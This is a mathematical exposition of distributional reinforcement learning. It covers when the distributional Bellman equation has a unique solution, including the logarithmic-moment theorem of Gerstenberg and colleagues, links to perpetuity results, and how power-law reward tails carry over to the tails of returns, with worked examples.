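Convergence can look slower in Cramér distance than in Wasserstein distance because √γ is closer to 1 than γ is, but most of the difference comes from the units. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a thousandfold reduction takes about 690 updates in Wasserstein distance and about 1,370 in Cramér distance. Two point masses separated by a distance a have a Wasserstein distance of a and a Cramér distance of √a, so for them a thousandfold reduction in Cramér distance is a millionfold reduction in Wasserstein distance.

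A general rule accounts for all these cases except the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose multiplying returns by γ multiplies a distance by γᶜ, and neither adding an independent reward nor mixing over next states can increase it. Then T multiplies the maximum distance over states by at most γᶜ. Gerstenberg and colleagues take this theorem from the 2023 textbook by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland. The exponent c is 1 for W_p with p ≥ 1 and ½ for Cramér distance. Scaling doesn't change total variation or Kolmogorov distance, so c would be 0 and the factor would be 1.

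Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Bellman Contraction under MMD*, study the same question for maximum mean discrepancy, a family of distances that compare distributions using a similarity function, or kernel. The bell-shaped radial basis function kernel does not give a contraction over all distributions, but it can when rewards are bounded. They also find that kernels that give faster contraction tend to be worse at telling distributions apart, so a fast rate is not enough reason to choose a distance.

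Using the maximum over states is difficult when there are very many of them, because it requires accuracy at every state at once. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) points this out and considers averages over states instead. The guaranteed rate of convergence is then slower. If the average weights states by how often the policy visits them, with later visits discounted, the factor for W_p is γ^(1 − 1/(2p)), according to a 2023 result by Wu and colleagues that *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) proves again. For p = 1 this is √γ instead of γ. The factor is larger because an update carries over errors from the next states, and a state's probability of coming next can be up to 1/γ times its weight in the average.

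### Rewards without a finite mean

The Wasserstein argument with p ≥ 1 applies only when rewards have a finite p-th moment, and so at least a finite mean. It also proves uniqueness only among distributions with a finite p-th moment. A solution with an infinite p-th moment would be infinitely far from the true one, so the contraction inequality would reduce to ∞ ≤ γ·∞, which does not rule that solution out.

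The initial distributions must also have finite p-th moments, although Rowland and colleagues state that the iterates converge in W̄_p from any initial distributions. Suppose we start the coin-flip process from a guess with an infinite mean. After n updates, the estimated return still includes 2⁻ⁿ times a draw from that guess, so its mean is still infinite. The W_1 error is therefore infinite after every update, even though the distributions converge weakly to the true return distribution.

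A small change to the distance extends the argument to some rewards without a mean. For p between 0 and 1, leave out the root and define

D_p(μ, ν) = inf E|X − Y|ᵖ.

This satisfies the triangle inequality because |a + b|ᵖ ≤ |a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ for such p. The four steps of the coupling proof still work, but they give a factor of γᵖ because there is no root. The space of distributions with a finite p-th moment is again complete. So if the rewards have a finite p-th moment for some p below 1, the equation has exactly one solution among distributions with a finite p-th moment.

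The contraction for p < 1 depends on taking the infimum over couplings. When p is below 1, one long move can add less to the total than several short ones, so pairing equal quantiles may not minimize that total. Gerstenberg and colleagues list the case p < 1 among the contracting distances, but they define the distance by pairing quantiles, and that distance can grow under the update. Let γ = 0.9 and p = ½, and suppose a state gives no reward and leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. One guess is that state a, for a = 1, 2, has return a with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. The other guess replaces the 0 with 3. The quantile distance between the guesses is 0.80 at each next state, but 0.95 at the first state after the update. The infimum falls from 0.58 to 0.55, which is the factor γ^p = √0.9 expected from the contraction.

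Cauchy rewards are the standard example of what this extension covers. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean, but its p-th moment is finite for every p below 1; for p = ½, it is √2. Suppose a single state gives an independent standard Cauchy reward at every step, with γ = ½. The sum of independent Cauchy variables is Cauchy, and their scales add, so the return is Cauchy with scale 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Starting from a guess of 0, the scale after n updates is 2 − 2¹⁻ⁿ. The ordinary Bellman equation does not apply here because the return has no mean, but repeated distributional updates still converge to the return distribution. The Cramér distance covers this example too, because it is finite between distributions with finite moments of order ½.

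Some rewards have tails too heavy for any of these distances. Suppose P(|R| > x) = 1/(log x)² for all x ≥ e. Then one reward in a hundred is larger in size than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and one in ten thousand is larger than e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. For any p > 0, xᵖ eventually grows faster than every power of log x, so E|R|ᵖ is infinite. We therefore can't use W_p or D_p to apply Banach's theorem, and the Cramér distance between the reward distribution and a point mass at 0 is also infinite. The equation still has a unique solution for these rewards, but proving it requires a condition on the logarithm of |R| instead of its powers.

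## When a solution exists and is unique: the theorem of Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel

The return can be finite even when the rewards have tails too heavy for any of these distances. A reward R that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so it matters only if |R| is at least roughly γ⁻ᵗ, which means log|R| is at least roughly t × log(1/γ). Gerstenberg and colleagues proved in 2023 that the equation has a solution exactly when log|R| has a finite expectation in every state that the agent keeps revisiting.

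### Four equivalent statements

Let log⁺x be log x for x ≥ 1 and 0 for smaller x. The logarithmic moment of a reward R is E[log⁺|R|]. A state is essential if the agent can get back to it from every state it leads to. If there are finitely many states, the agent returns infinitely often to any essential state it reaches and visits each inessential state only finitely many times.

Fix a policy, and suppose that there are finitely many states and that γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem says that the following are equivalent:

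- The distributional Bellman operator T has a fixed point.
- From every starting state, the series R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … converges almost surely, which means with probability 1.
- The reward has a finite logarithmic moment in every essential state.
- Repeated application of T converges weakly from every initial guess. (Convergence from a single guess is enough to imply the rest.)

If these conditions hold, T has only one fixed point, the collection of true return distributions, and the updates converge to it from any initial guess. This rules out the heavier-tailed solutions that the contraction argument could not exclude.

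The condition on the logarithm is very weak. Any reward with a finite p-th moment for some p > 0 satisfies it, because log x is at most xᵖ/p for x ≥ 1. The rewards with P(|R| > x) = 1/(log x)² for x ≥ e, which were too heavy-tailed for the contraction argument, also satisfy it. For these rewards, log|R| exceeds y with probability 1 when 0 ≤ y < 1 and 1/y² when y ≥ 1. Integrating this probability over y ≥ 0 gives an expectation of 1 + 1 = 2.

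The theorem concerns the full system of equations, which has no solution if even one essential state has an infinite logarithmic moment. But the states from which the agent can never reach that state form a smaller system, which may still have a solution.

### Uniqueness without moments

The proof begins with a formula for repeated updates. Let S_n be the sum of the first n discounted rewards and I_n the state after n steps. For each state j, let W_j be an independent draw from the initial guess for j. After n updates, the distribution for state i is that of

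S_n + γⁿW_{I_n}, starting from I₀ = i.

There are only finitely many states, so |W_{I_n}| is at most the largest of |W_1|, …, |W_d|, which is finite and does not depend on n. Therefore γⁿ|W_{I_n}| tends to 0, however heavy the tails of the initial guess are.

Suppose that η is a fixed point and use it as the initial guess. The updates leave it unchanged, so the formula gives the distribution η_i for every n. Since the second term vanishes, S_n converges weakly to η_i. But S_n depends only on the rewards and the path, so it has the same limit for every fixed point, and any two fixed points must be equal. Updates from any other guess also converge to η_i, because the second term still vanishes.

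Conversely, if the updates converge weakly, their limit is a fixed point of T, because T is continuous under weak convergence and applying it once more doesn't change the limit. It remains to show that S_n converges weakly from every starting state exactly when it converges almost surely, and that both kinds of convergence depend on the logarithmic moment.

### Why a finite logarithmic moment is enough

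The agent visits non-essential states only finitely often, so their rewards add a finite amount to the return. We can therefore ignore these rewards and consider only what happens once the agent is among essential states.

Call a reward at time t large if |R_t| ≥ γ^(−t/2). A reward that is not large contributes less than γ^(t/2) after discounting. A large one must have log⁺|R_t| ≥ ½t × log(1/γ). For any non-negative random variable Y, the sum of P(Y ≥ t) over t = 1, 2, … is at most E[Y]. If there is only one state, the expected number of large rewards after time 0 is therefore at most

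2E[log⁺|R|] / log(1/γ).

With several states, the sum of this bound over the states is still finite, so the expected number of large rewards is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost surely only finitely many large rewards occur. After the last one, every term of the series is smaller than the corresponding term of the geometric series with ratio √γ, so the return converges absolutely. Gerstenberg and colleagues allow a range of thresholds for a large reward, and the square root is just a convenient choice.

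### Why an infinite logarithmic moment prevents convergence

Now suppose that the reward in some essential state i has an infinite logarithmic moment. For any K > 1, the series diverges by the root test if infinitely many of its terms exceed Kᵗ in absolute value. The discounted reward γᵗR_t does so when log|R_t| > t × log(K/γ).

Once the agent has reached i, it keeps coming back. The time of its j-th visit grows in proportion to j, since the average gap between visits converges to a finite number. The threshold for log|R| at the j-th visit is therefore about a constant times j. The probabilities that log|R| exceeds these thresholds sum to infinity over j, because log⁺|R| has infinite expectation.

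The second Borel–Cantelli lemma shows that if independent events have an infinite expected number of occurrences, then infinitely many of them occur. This can fail for dependent events, and here the events depend on one another through the agent's path. The proof therefore fixes the visit times. Given those times, the rewards collected at i are independent, so the lemma applies. (Because a reward may also depend on the next state, the full proof treats each pair of consecutive states as a single state.) Infinitely many discounted rewards are then larger than Kᵗ, so the series diverges.

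This leaves one gap. A fixed point guarantees only that the distribution of S_n converges, and a distribution can converge while the outcomes do not. If we toss a new coin at every step, for example, the distribution of the latest toss never changes, but the tosses themselves keep switching between heads and tails. The proof has to show that nothing like this can happen to S_n. It does so by symmetrisation:

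1. Keep the path fixed and draw a second, independent set of rewards along it, with running total S′_n. Given the path, the difference D_n = S_n − S′_n is a sum of independent terms, each symmetric about 0.
2. The difference between two independent copies of a reward also has an infinite logarithmic moment. By the argument above, D_n diverges almost surely.
3. When a sum of independent symmetric terms diverges, a standard theorem says that its size exceeds any fixed bound with probability tending to 1. So P(|D_n| > 2C) tends to 1 for every C.
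4. If |D_n| > 2C, then |S_n| or |S′_n| must exceed C. These two are equally likely to do so, and therefore P(|S_n| > C) is at least ½ in the limit.

For every C, at least half the probability ends up outside the interval from −C to C. A limiting distribution would have almost all its probability inside some such interval, so S_n has no limiting distribution and T has no fixed point.

The last step of the published proof mistakenly uses the same bound C for both D_n and S_n. For example, if a fair coin toss gives 1 or −1, the difference between two tosses exceeds 1 in absolute value half the time, but a single toss never does. The conclusion still holds because C can be any number.

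### Why the discount factor drops out

The condition does not depend on γ. Changing γ multiplies the threshold for log|R_t| by a constant, and dividing a random variable by a constant does not change whether its expectation is finite. So if the return is finite for γ = 0.5, it is also finite for γ = 0.999.

The discount factor affects how long large rewards continue to matter. For example, if a single state gives independent rewards with P(|R| > x) = 1/(log x)², the expected number of rewards that exceed 1 in size after discounting is 19.5 for γ = 0.9 and 199.5 for γ = 0.99.

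Suppose instead that P(|R| > x) = 1/log x for x ≥ e. With γ = 0.9, about 120 of the first million discounted rewards exceed 1 in size, and every tenfold increase in the number of rewards adds about 22 more. Over an infinite run, the expected number is infinite for every γ, because the probability that the discounted reward at time t exceeds 1 in size falls in proportion to 1/t, and the harmonic series diverges.

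The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. If rewards are at most 1 in size and γ = 0.9, the rewards after step 1,000 add less than 10⁻⁴⁴ to the return in total. With the 1/(log x)² rewards, the chance that at least one reward after step 1,000 exceeds 1 after discounting is still about 9%. The updates converge in both cases, but much more slowly than γⁿ in the second.

### Cauchy rewards: a distribution without an expected value

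Suppose one state gives an independent standard Cauchy reward at every step, with γ = 0.9. The logarithmic moment is finite (about 0.58), so the equation has exactly one solution. The scales add as they did with γ = ½, so the return is Cauchy with scale 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This satisfies the equation because the reward has scale 1 and the discounted later return has scale 9, which add to 10.

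Half of all returns lie between −10 and 10, and about one in 157 is larger than 1,000 in absolute value. The return has no expected value, so averaging simulated returns does not help. Because the return has a Cauchy distribution, the average of n independent simulated returns has the same distribution as a single return, even when n is a million. The median and the other quantiles are well defined, and we can estimate them from simulations in the usual way.

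### Rewards that are too heavy, and where they do no harm

If P(|R| > x) = 1/log x for x ≥ e, about one reward in ten is larger than 22,000 in absolute value, and about one in 710 is too large to store as a standard double-precision number. The logarithmic moment is infinite, so if a state gives such rewards and always returns to itself, the equation has no solution for any γ between 0 and 1.

These rewards do not prevent a solution if they occur only in states that the agent eventually leaves for good. Suppose that the machine that breaks with probability 0.1 each hour earns a reward of this kind for each working hour and 0 once it is broken. It works for ten hours on average, so only finitely many of its rewards are nonzero, and its return is finite, although it can be extremely large. Only the broken state is essential, because a broken machine never works again. The rewards in that state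 are 0, so the equation has a unique solution.

Now suppose a repair crew restarts a broken machine with probability 0.001 per hour. Both states become essential and the equation has no solution for either, even though the machine is broken about 99% of the time. It doesn't matter how often the agent returns, as long as it always returns eventually.

Gerstenberg and colleagues also state the condition for state-action pairs, where it applies only to pairs that the agent keeps revisiting under the chosen policy. Suppose an agent is always in the same state and can choose between a safe action and one with 1/log x rewards. Its return is finite if it always chooses the safe action, but no longer exists if it explores by taking the other action once in a thousand steps on average.

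### What goes wrong without discounting

If a single state gives no reward and γ = 1, the equation reduces to G =ᵈ G, which every distribution satisfies. If γ is below 1 instead, the equation implies G =ᵈ γⁿG for every n. The right-hand side tends to 0 as n grows, so the only solution is a return of exactly 0.

If γ = 1 and the state gives a reward that is not always 0, there is no solution. This follows from a theorem that Alsmeyer and Buckmann (2016), in *Stability of perpetuities in Markovian environment*, restate from earlier work. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 at every step, and a solution would have to stay the same when shifted one unit to the right, which no probability distribution does.

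With several states, the existence of a solution to an undiscounted equation no longer implies that the total reward converges. Suppose an agent alternates between two states, receiving 1 in the first and −1 in the second. From the first state, the running total is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Yet we can choose any distribution for the return from the second state, add 1 to get the return from the first, and both equations hold.

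Undiscounted problems that end are easier to handle, but we have to specify the return at the end. If the machine earns 1 for each working hour and γ = 1, the equation for the broken state is again G =ᵈ G, which allows any value. If we set the return of a broken machine to 0, the return of a working machine is the number of hours it lasts, with a mean of 10.

### Earlier results on perpetuities

With only one state, the distributional Bellman equation is G =ᵈ R + γG, where the G on the right is independent of R. This is a special case of the perpetuity equation

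X =ᵈ AX + B,

in which A is a random discount factor, B is a random payment, and X on the right is independent of both. The name comes from insurance and finance, where X is the present value of a stream of payments that never ends. Vervaat studied the equation in 1979, and Goldie and Maller settled the question of convergence in 2000.

Alsmeyer and Buckmann give a slightly stronger version of Goldie and Maller's result. Suppose that A is never 0 and B is not always 0, and let A₁, A₂, … be independent draws of the discount. The discounted payments add up to a finite number exactly when the product A₁A₂…A_n tends to 0 almost surely and E[J(log⁺|B|)] is finite, where

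J(x) = x / E[min(X⁺, x)], with X = −log|A| and X⁺ = max(X, 0),

for x > 0, and J(0) = 1. (If A is never below 1 in size, J(x) is simply x, but the product cannot then tend to 0.) The function J compares the size of a payment with how fast the random discounts shrink. If A is always γ, then J(x) is x/log(1/γ) once x is above log(1/γ), and the condition is just a finite logarithmic moment of B.

For a single state, then, the 2023 theorem adds nothing new about existence or uniqueness. Goldie and Maller's result also gives more information when the condition fails. It shows that, apart from degenerate cases in which a constant solves the equation, the size of the running total exceeds any fixed bound with probability tending to 1. The symmetrisation argument above shows only that it does so with probability at least ½.

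Vervaat, and Goldie and Maller, also found every case in which the perpetuity equation has a solution. In the cases other than the main one, the discounts have size 1 or their product becomes arbitrarily large. For example, X =ᵈ 2X − 1 has the solution X = 1, though the corresponding series diverges. None of these other cases can occur with a constant γ strictly between 0 and 1.

### From one state to many

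With several states, the rewards and discounts are no longer independent, because they depend on the agent's path. Alsmeyer and Buckmann studied perpetuities whose payments and discounts depend on a Markov chain. The chain can have infinitely many states, provided it is ergodic, meaning that it returns to every state in finite time on average and is not locked into a periodic cycle.

They found behaviour that cannot occur with independent payments and discounts. In one example, the chain repeatedly moves from a central state to one of infinitely many side states and straight back. The rarer the side state, the larger the factor by which the trip out multiplies the accumulated discount. The trip back cancels this factor and also halves the accumulated discount. The accumulated discount therefore tends to 0 at visits to the centre, but between visits it repeatedly becomes arbitrarily large.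 The payments are small enough at the right times that their discounted series still converges. But if we add an initial guess multiplied by the accumulated discount, the result can converge in distribution without converging almost surely.

The theory behind these results is difficult because the logarithm of the accumulated discount can both rise and fall. Alsmeyer and Buckmann needed a theory of such random walks, which they developed in *Fluctuation theory for Markov random walks* (2016). In the distributional Bellman equation, this logarithm is always −n × log(1/γ) after n steps, so Gerstenberg and colleagues could use standard probability lemmas instead.

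For a finite ergodic chain with constant γ, Alsmeyer and Buckmann had already shown that there is at most one fixed point. They expressed the condition for its existence in terms of the total discounted reward between successive visits to a state. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these earlier results imply part of their theorem and that the techniques are similar. They also note that Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland had already proved the convergence of repeated updates in a similar way in their 2023 textbook.

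The theorem was new in three respects:

- It covers every finite chain. The agent may leave some states for good, end up in one of several groups of states that it can never leave, or go round in a fixed cycle. These are all common in reinforcement learning.
- It gives a condition that we can check separately for each state. Brandt's 1986 theorem on perpetuities, applied to all the returns together as a vector, would give existence if the reward in every state had a finite logarithmic moment. The 2023 theorem requires this only of essential states, and shows that it is necessary there.
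- It proves uniqueness among all probability distributions, not only those with a finite p-th moment.

In many reinforcement learning problems, a solution clearly exists. With finitely many states and actions and a fixed reward for each state-action pair, the rewards are bounded, so the return is finite. Gerstenberg and colleagues point to insurance, finance and work on choosing between actions with heavy-tailed rewards as areas where existence is a more serious question. But many of the studies they cite add up finitely many undiscounted rewards, so existence is not a problem there either.

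### What changes outside the theorem's assumptions

With infinitely many states, uniqueness can fail even when all rewards are 0. Suppose γ = ½ and the agent starts in state 0 and always moves from state k to state k + 1. The true return is 0 in every state, but a return of 2ᵏ from each state k also satisfies the equation, because half of 2ᵏ⁺¹ is 2ᵏ. The uniqueness proof fails here because this second solution doubles with every step, which exactly cancels the discount.

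If state k gives a fixed reward of 2ᵏ instead, an agent starting in state 0 gets a discounted reward of 1 at every step, so its return is infinite. The equation still has infinitely many solutions, because a return of 2ᵏ(a − k) from each state k satisfies it for any number a. No state in this chain is essential, so the theorem's condition on rewards would hold trivially. Alsmeyer and Buckmann exclude such chains by requiring the agent to keep returning to every state.

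Infinite or continuous state spaces therefore need extra assumptions, which so far have usually been bounds on moments. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies returns with several components and proves uniqueness within a class of distributions that satisfy such a bound and have sufficiently smooth densities.

The theorem also doesn't cover discounts that vary at random, although the results on perpetuities cover the case of a single state. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 and multiplies all later rewards by ½ or 3/2 with equal probability, independently of the past. The average discount is 1, so the ordinary Bellman equation is v = 1 + v, which has no solution. But the average logarithm of the discount is negative (about −0.14), so the accumulated discount tends to 0 almost surely, and the distributional equation has a unique solution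 with infinite mean.

The theorem also requires a fixed policy. It concerns repeated application of the same operator T, and an agent that changes its policy as it learns also changes T. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) uses the same name for a different equation, which includes a maximisation over policies. It notes that the name previously referred to computing the distribution of accumulated rewards under a fixed policy.

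Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, replace the discounted sum with other ways of combining rewards, such as taking the largest discounted reward. They prove uniqueness for deterministic problems by a contraction argument and leave a full study of the difficulties with random outcomes to later work.

The clearest later use of the theorem is in the 2024 paper on algorithms by Gerstenberg and colleagues, which approximates return distributions for problems with known transition probabilities and possibly heavy-tailed rewards. It assumes that the rewards have a finite logarithmic moment for every combination of state, action and next state, which is slightly more than the theorem requires. The theorem then guarantees that the algorithms have exactly one collection of return distributions to approximate. This guarantee is unnecessary in work that assumes bounded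 rewards, such as *Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026), where all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

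## How the tails of rewards determine the tails of returns

A finite logarithmic moment guarantees that the return exists, but we can infer very little from it about how often the return is extreme without knowing more about the rewards. Gerstenberg and colleagues collect the standard results for bounded rewards and for rewards with finite moments, which put upper limits on the probability of a large return. They then prove a theorem that gives the probability itself, in the limit of very large returns, when the rewards have power-law tails.

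### Bounded rewards and finite moments

Consider every state j that an agent starting in state i can reach, including states it soon leaves for good.

- If every reward in these states is at most K in size, the return from i is at most K/(1 − γ) in size.
- If E[exp(θ|R_j|)] is finite in all of them for some θ > 0, then E[exp(θ|G_i|)] is finite for the same θ.
- If E|R_j|ᵖ is finite in all of them, so is E|G_i|ᵖ.

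The bound for bounded rewards is a geometric series, K + γK + γ²K + …, and a constant reward of K attains it.

For p ≥ 1, we can measure the size of a random variable X by (E|X|ᵖ)^(1/p), which obeys the triangle inequality. If M is the largest size of any reachable state's reward, the reward at time t adds at most γᵗM, so the return's size is at most M/(1 − γ). The 2024 paper by Gerstenberg and colleagues states the result for every positive p. When p is below 1, |a + b|ᵖ ≤ |a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ replaces the triangle inequality, and E|G_i|ᵖ is at most 1/(1 − γᵖ) times the largest E|R_j|ᵖ.

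The exponential case uses the fact that the rewards are independent once we fix the agent's path through the states. The expectation of exp(θ|G|) is therefore at most the product of the expectations of exp(θγᵗ|R_t|). The function x^(γᵗ) is concave for positive x, so each factor is at most c^(γᵗ), where c is the largest value of E[exp(θ|R|)] for any step the agent can make. The exponents 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the product is at most c^(1/(1 − γ)).

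Suppose a single state gives independent, exponentially distributed rewards with mean 1, so that P(R > x) = e⁻ˣ, and let γ = 0.9. For θ = ½, c is 2 and the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while the true value for the return is about 358. Both the reward and the return have a finite exponential moment exactly when θ < 1, so their tails fall at the same exponential rate. But a single reward exceeds 20 about twice in a billion draws, while the return exceeds 20 about once in 2,000. For very large x, the return is about 780,000 times as likely as a single reward to exceed x.

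The rate stays the same only because the rewards are independent. If the agent drew one exponential reward R and received R at every step, its return would be 10R, which exceeds 20 with probability 13.5% and has a finite exponential moment only for θ < 0.1. This can't happen in the finite model, because the state would have to record R, which has infinitely many possible values. Such repetition can easily occur in a real problem, when one failure causes the same damage every day.

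By Markov's inequality, P(|G| > x) is at most E|G|ᵖ/xᵖ when the p-th moment of the return G is finite, and at most E[exp(θ|G|)] × e^(−θx) when the exponential moment is finite. These are only upper bounds, so a return with a finite second moment can be bounded or can have a tail that falls like x⁻³.

### Regularly varying tails

The simplest power-law tail is that of the Pareto distribution, P(R > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1. With α = 2, doubling the threshold always divides the probability by four. Regular variation requires this kind of scaling only in the limit. The tail of |R| is regularly varying with index α > 0 if

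P(|R| > tx) / P(|R| > x) → t^(−α) as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Equivalently, P(|R| > x) = x^(−α)L(x), where L is slowly varying, meaning that L(tx)/L(x) tends to 1 as x grows, for every t > 0. Constants and log x are both slowly varying. For R to be regularly varying, the share of positive values among those with |R| > x must also tend to some number q between 0 and 1 as x grows.

If R has index α, the moment E|R|ᵖ is finite for p < α and infinite for p > α. Whether it is finite at p = α depends on L. Gerstenberg and colleagues call a variable Pareto-like if L can be chosen to be constant. Their examples include the Cauchy distribution, with α = 1, and the stable distributions with α < 2.

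Many distributions are not regularly varying. An exponential tail falls faster than any power, and so does the tail of a lognormal reward, which has finite moments of every order but no finite exponential moment. A tail of 1/(log x)² falls more slowly than any power. The return exists for all three of these rewards, but the power-law theorem does not apply to them.

### The power-tail theorem

Let I_t be the agent's state after t steps. Suppose that α > 0 and a slowly varying L are the same for every state j reachable from i, and that

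P(R_j > x) ≈ q_j c_j x^(−α)L(x) and P(R_j < −x) ≈ (1 − q_j) c_j x^(−α)L(x)

for large x. The constant c_j measures how heavy the tail is in state j. It can be 0, which covers states with lighter tails, but at least one reachable state must have c_j > 0. Define the weights

w_ij = (1 − γ^α) Σ_t γ^(αt) P(I_t = j given I_0 = i),

where t runs over 0, 1, 2, …. Then

P(G_i > x) / (x^(−α)L(x)) → (1/(1 − γ^α)) Σ_j w_ij q_j c_j,

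and the same holds for P(G_i < −x) with 1 − q_j in place of q_j. The return is therefore regularly varying with the same index α as the heaviest-tailed rewards.

The weights for a given i add up to 1. They are the probabilities of finding the agent in each state at a random time N, where N = t has probability (1 − γ^α)γ^(αt). (At the end of the proof, where the two tails are added together, the factor 1/(1 − γ^α) is missing from the formula for P(|G_i| > x). The theorem itself includes it.)

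With one state, the tail of the return is 1/(1 − γ^α) times the tail of a single reward. The example of Cauchy rewards with γ = 0.9 agrees with this formula. There α = 1, so the factor is 10, and the scale of the return is also 10 times the scale of the reward.

### Why one large reward is enough

If two independent rewards are Pareto with α = 2, the probability that at least one exceeds 100 is about 2 in 10,000, while the probability that both exceed 50 is (1/2,500)², or about 1 in 6 million. So when the sum is above 100, usually one reward was very large and the other was ordinary. By contrast, if two exponential rewards add up to exactly 100, the first is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, so both have usually contributed a lot.

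For power-law rewards, we can therefore find the probability of a large return by adding up the chances that each reward is large enough on its own. A reward at time t has to exceed x/γᵗ to push the return past x, and if it comes from state j this has probability of about

q_j c_j (x/γᵗ)^(−α)L(x) = γ^(αt) × q_j c_j x^(−α)L(x).

Multiplying by the probability of being in state j at time t and summing over j and t gives the theorem's formula.

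The same reasoning gives a quick way to compute the result. Write C_i for the right-tail constant of the return from i, and k_i = q_i c_i for that of the reward. For R_i + γG_J to be very large, either the immediate reward or the later return must be very large, so

C_i = k_i + γ^α Σ_j p_ij C_j.

This is an ordinary Bellman equation, with tail constants in place of mean rewards and γ^α in place of γ. The way the reward is paired with the next state can change the variance completely, but it does not affect the limit, because the immediate reward and the later return are almost never both extreme.

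In *Tail probabilities for infinite series of regularly varying random vectors*, Hult and Samorodnitsky (2008) prove a more general version of this principle. They sum independent regularly varying terms Z_t multiplied by coefficients A_t, which can be random as long as A_t does not depend on Z_t or any later term. If the coefficients are nonnegative and satisfy certain moment conditions, the tail of the sum is ΣE[A_t^α] times the tail of a single term. Setting A_t = γᵗ gives the factor 1/(1 − γ^α) again. These discount factors shrink much faster than convergence requires. *Regular variation of infinite series of processes with random coefficients* (2014) restates a criterion under which the coefficients 1, ½, ⅓, … are also enough for convergence when the terms have mean zero and α = 2.

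States that the agent eventually leaves affect the tail of the return, although they don't affect whether the return exists. Suppose the machine that breaks with probability 0.1 each hour earns a Pareto reward with α = 2 for each working hour and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the tail constant of the return satisfies C = 1 + 0.81 × 0.9 × C, which gives C = 3.69. Without discounting, the equation becomes C = 1 + 0.9C, which gives C = 10, the average number of hours that the machine works. Hult and Samorodnitsky also obtain this undiscounted result, as a rule for sums with a random number of terms.

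The tail constant is proportional to how often the agent takes the action with heavy-tailed rewards. If an agent takes an action with Pareto rewards once in a thousand steps and a safe action otherwise, the constant is 0.001 for each step's reward and 0.001/(1 − γ^α) for the return, while the tail index is still α.

### A safe state that leads to a dangerous one

Let γ = 0.9 and α = 2. State 1 has light-tailed rewards, and at each step the agent moves from it to state 2 with probability ½. State 2 is absorbing, so the agent never leaves it. The reward at each step in state 2 is −L, where the losses L are independent and each exceeds x with probability x⁻² for x ≥ 1.

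Only state 2 has a heavy tail, with c_2 = 1 and q_2 = 0, because all its large rewards are negative. From state 2 the agent is always in state 2, so w_22 = 1 and the constant for large negative returns is

1/(1 − 0.81) = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26.

Starting from state 1, the agent is still there after t steps with probability (½)ᵗ. Therefore

w_11 = 0.19 × Σ_t (0.81 × ½)ᵗ = 0.19/0.595 ≈ 0.32,

which leaves w_12 ≈ 0.68. The constant from state 1 is 0.68 × 5.26 ≈ 3.58. The recursion gives the same answer, since C_1 = 0.81 × (½C_1 + ½ × 5.26) also has the solution 3.58.

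The probability of a return below −1,000 is about 5.3 in a million from state 2 and 3.6 in a million from state 1, so starting in the safe state removes only about a third of the risk. If the agent moved to state 2 with probability 0.01 per step instead of ½, the constant from state 1 would fall to about 0.22, but the tail would still decay only like x⁻².

When an agent that starts in state 2 has an extremely low return, the loss responsible came at time t with probability of about 0.19 × 0.81ᵗ. It came at the first step (t = 0) in about 19% of such cases, and after about 4.3 steps on average. Later losses are just as likely to be enormous, but because of discounting they have to be larger to have the same effect on the return.

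For a cost whose tail follows a power law with exponent α > 1, the average of the worst outcomes (the CVaR) is about α/(α − 1) times the value at which they begin (the value at risk). Here α = 2, so the CVaR is about twice the value at risk. With a tail fraction β of one in a million, the value at risk of the total discounted loss is about 1,900 from state 1 and 2,300 from state 2, and the CVaR is about 3,800 from state 1 and 4,600 from state 2. At α = 1.1 the factor would be 11, and for α < 1 the CVaR is infinite.

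Stronger discounting lowers the constant without changing the index. The constant from state 2 is 1.33 with γ = 0.5 and about 50 with γ = 0.99. If a single loss repeated forever, the factor would be 1/(1 − γ)^α instead of 1/(1 − γ^α). At γ = 0.9, this would raise it from 5.26 to 100. As with exponential rewards, assuming independence when losses persist would greatly understate the risk.

### One equation for all states

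Gerstenberg and colleagues prove the power-tail theorem by combining the equations for the d states into a single equation for a random vector, a type of equation that already has a well-developed theory. They believe nobody had pointed out this connection before.

The idea is to draw a reward and a next state for all d states in one experiment. Let **R** be the vector of the rewards R_1, …, R_d, and let **J** be the d × d matrix that has γ in row i at the column of i's next state, and 0 everywhere else. If **G** is a vector of returns, row i of **JG** + **R** is the reward from state i plus γ times the return from its next state. The combined equation is

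**G** =ᵈ **JG** + **R**,

where the **G** on the right is independent of **J** and **R**. In the two-state example, the second row of **J** is always (0, 0.9), and the first row is (0.9, 0) or (0, 0.9) with probability ½ each.

The Bellman equation does not specify how the draws for different states are related, so we can choose a coupling. If the returns exist, the vector equation has exactly one solution for each coupling. The coupling can affect the joint distribution of G_1, …, G_d, but each G_i always has the return distribution of state i.

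The proof draws the rewards for different states independently. Two entries of **R** are therefore very unlikely to be extreme at the same time, so an extreme **R** typically has one huge entry and otherwise ordinary ones. The returns are still dependent. In the two-state example, suppose one agent starts in each state. Once the agent from state 1 has entered state 2, both agents suffer the same losses, including any extreme one, because there is only one draw for state 2 at each step.

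Row i of the product of t independent copies of **J** has a single nonzero entry, γᵗ, in the column of the state that an agent starting from i reaches after t steps. An extreme reward in that state at time t is therefore multiplied by γᵗ in G_i. Adding up these contributions with a theorem from a 2016 book by Buraczewski, Damek and Mikosch gives the weights w_ij.

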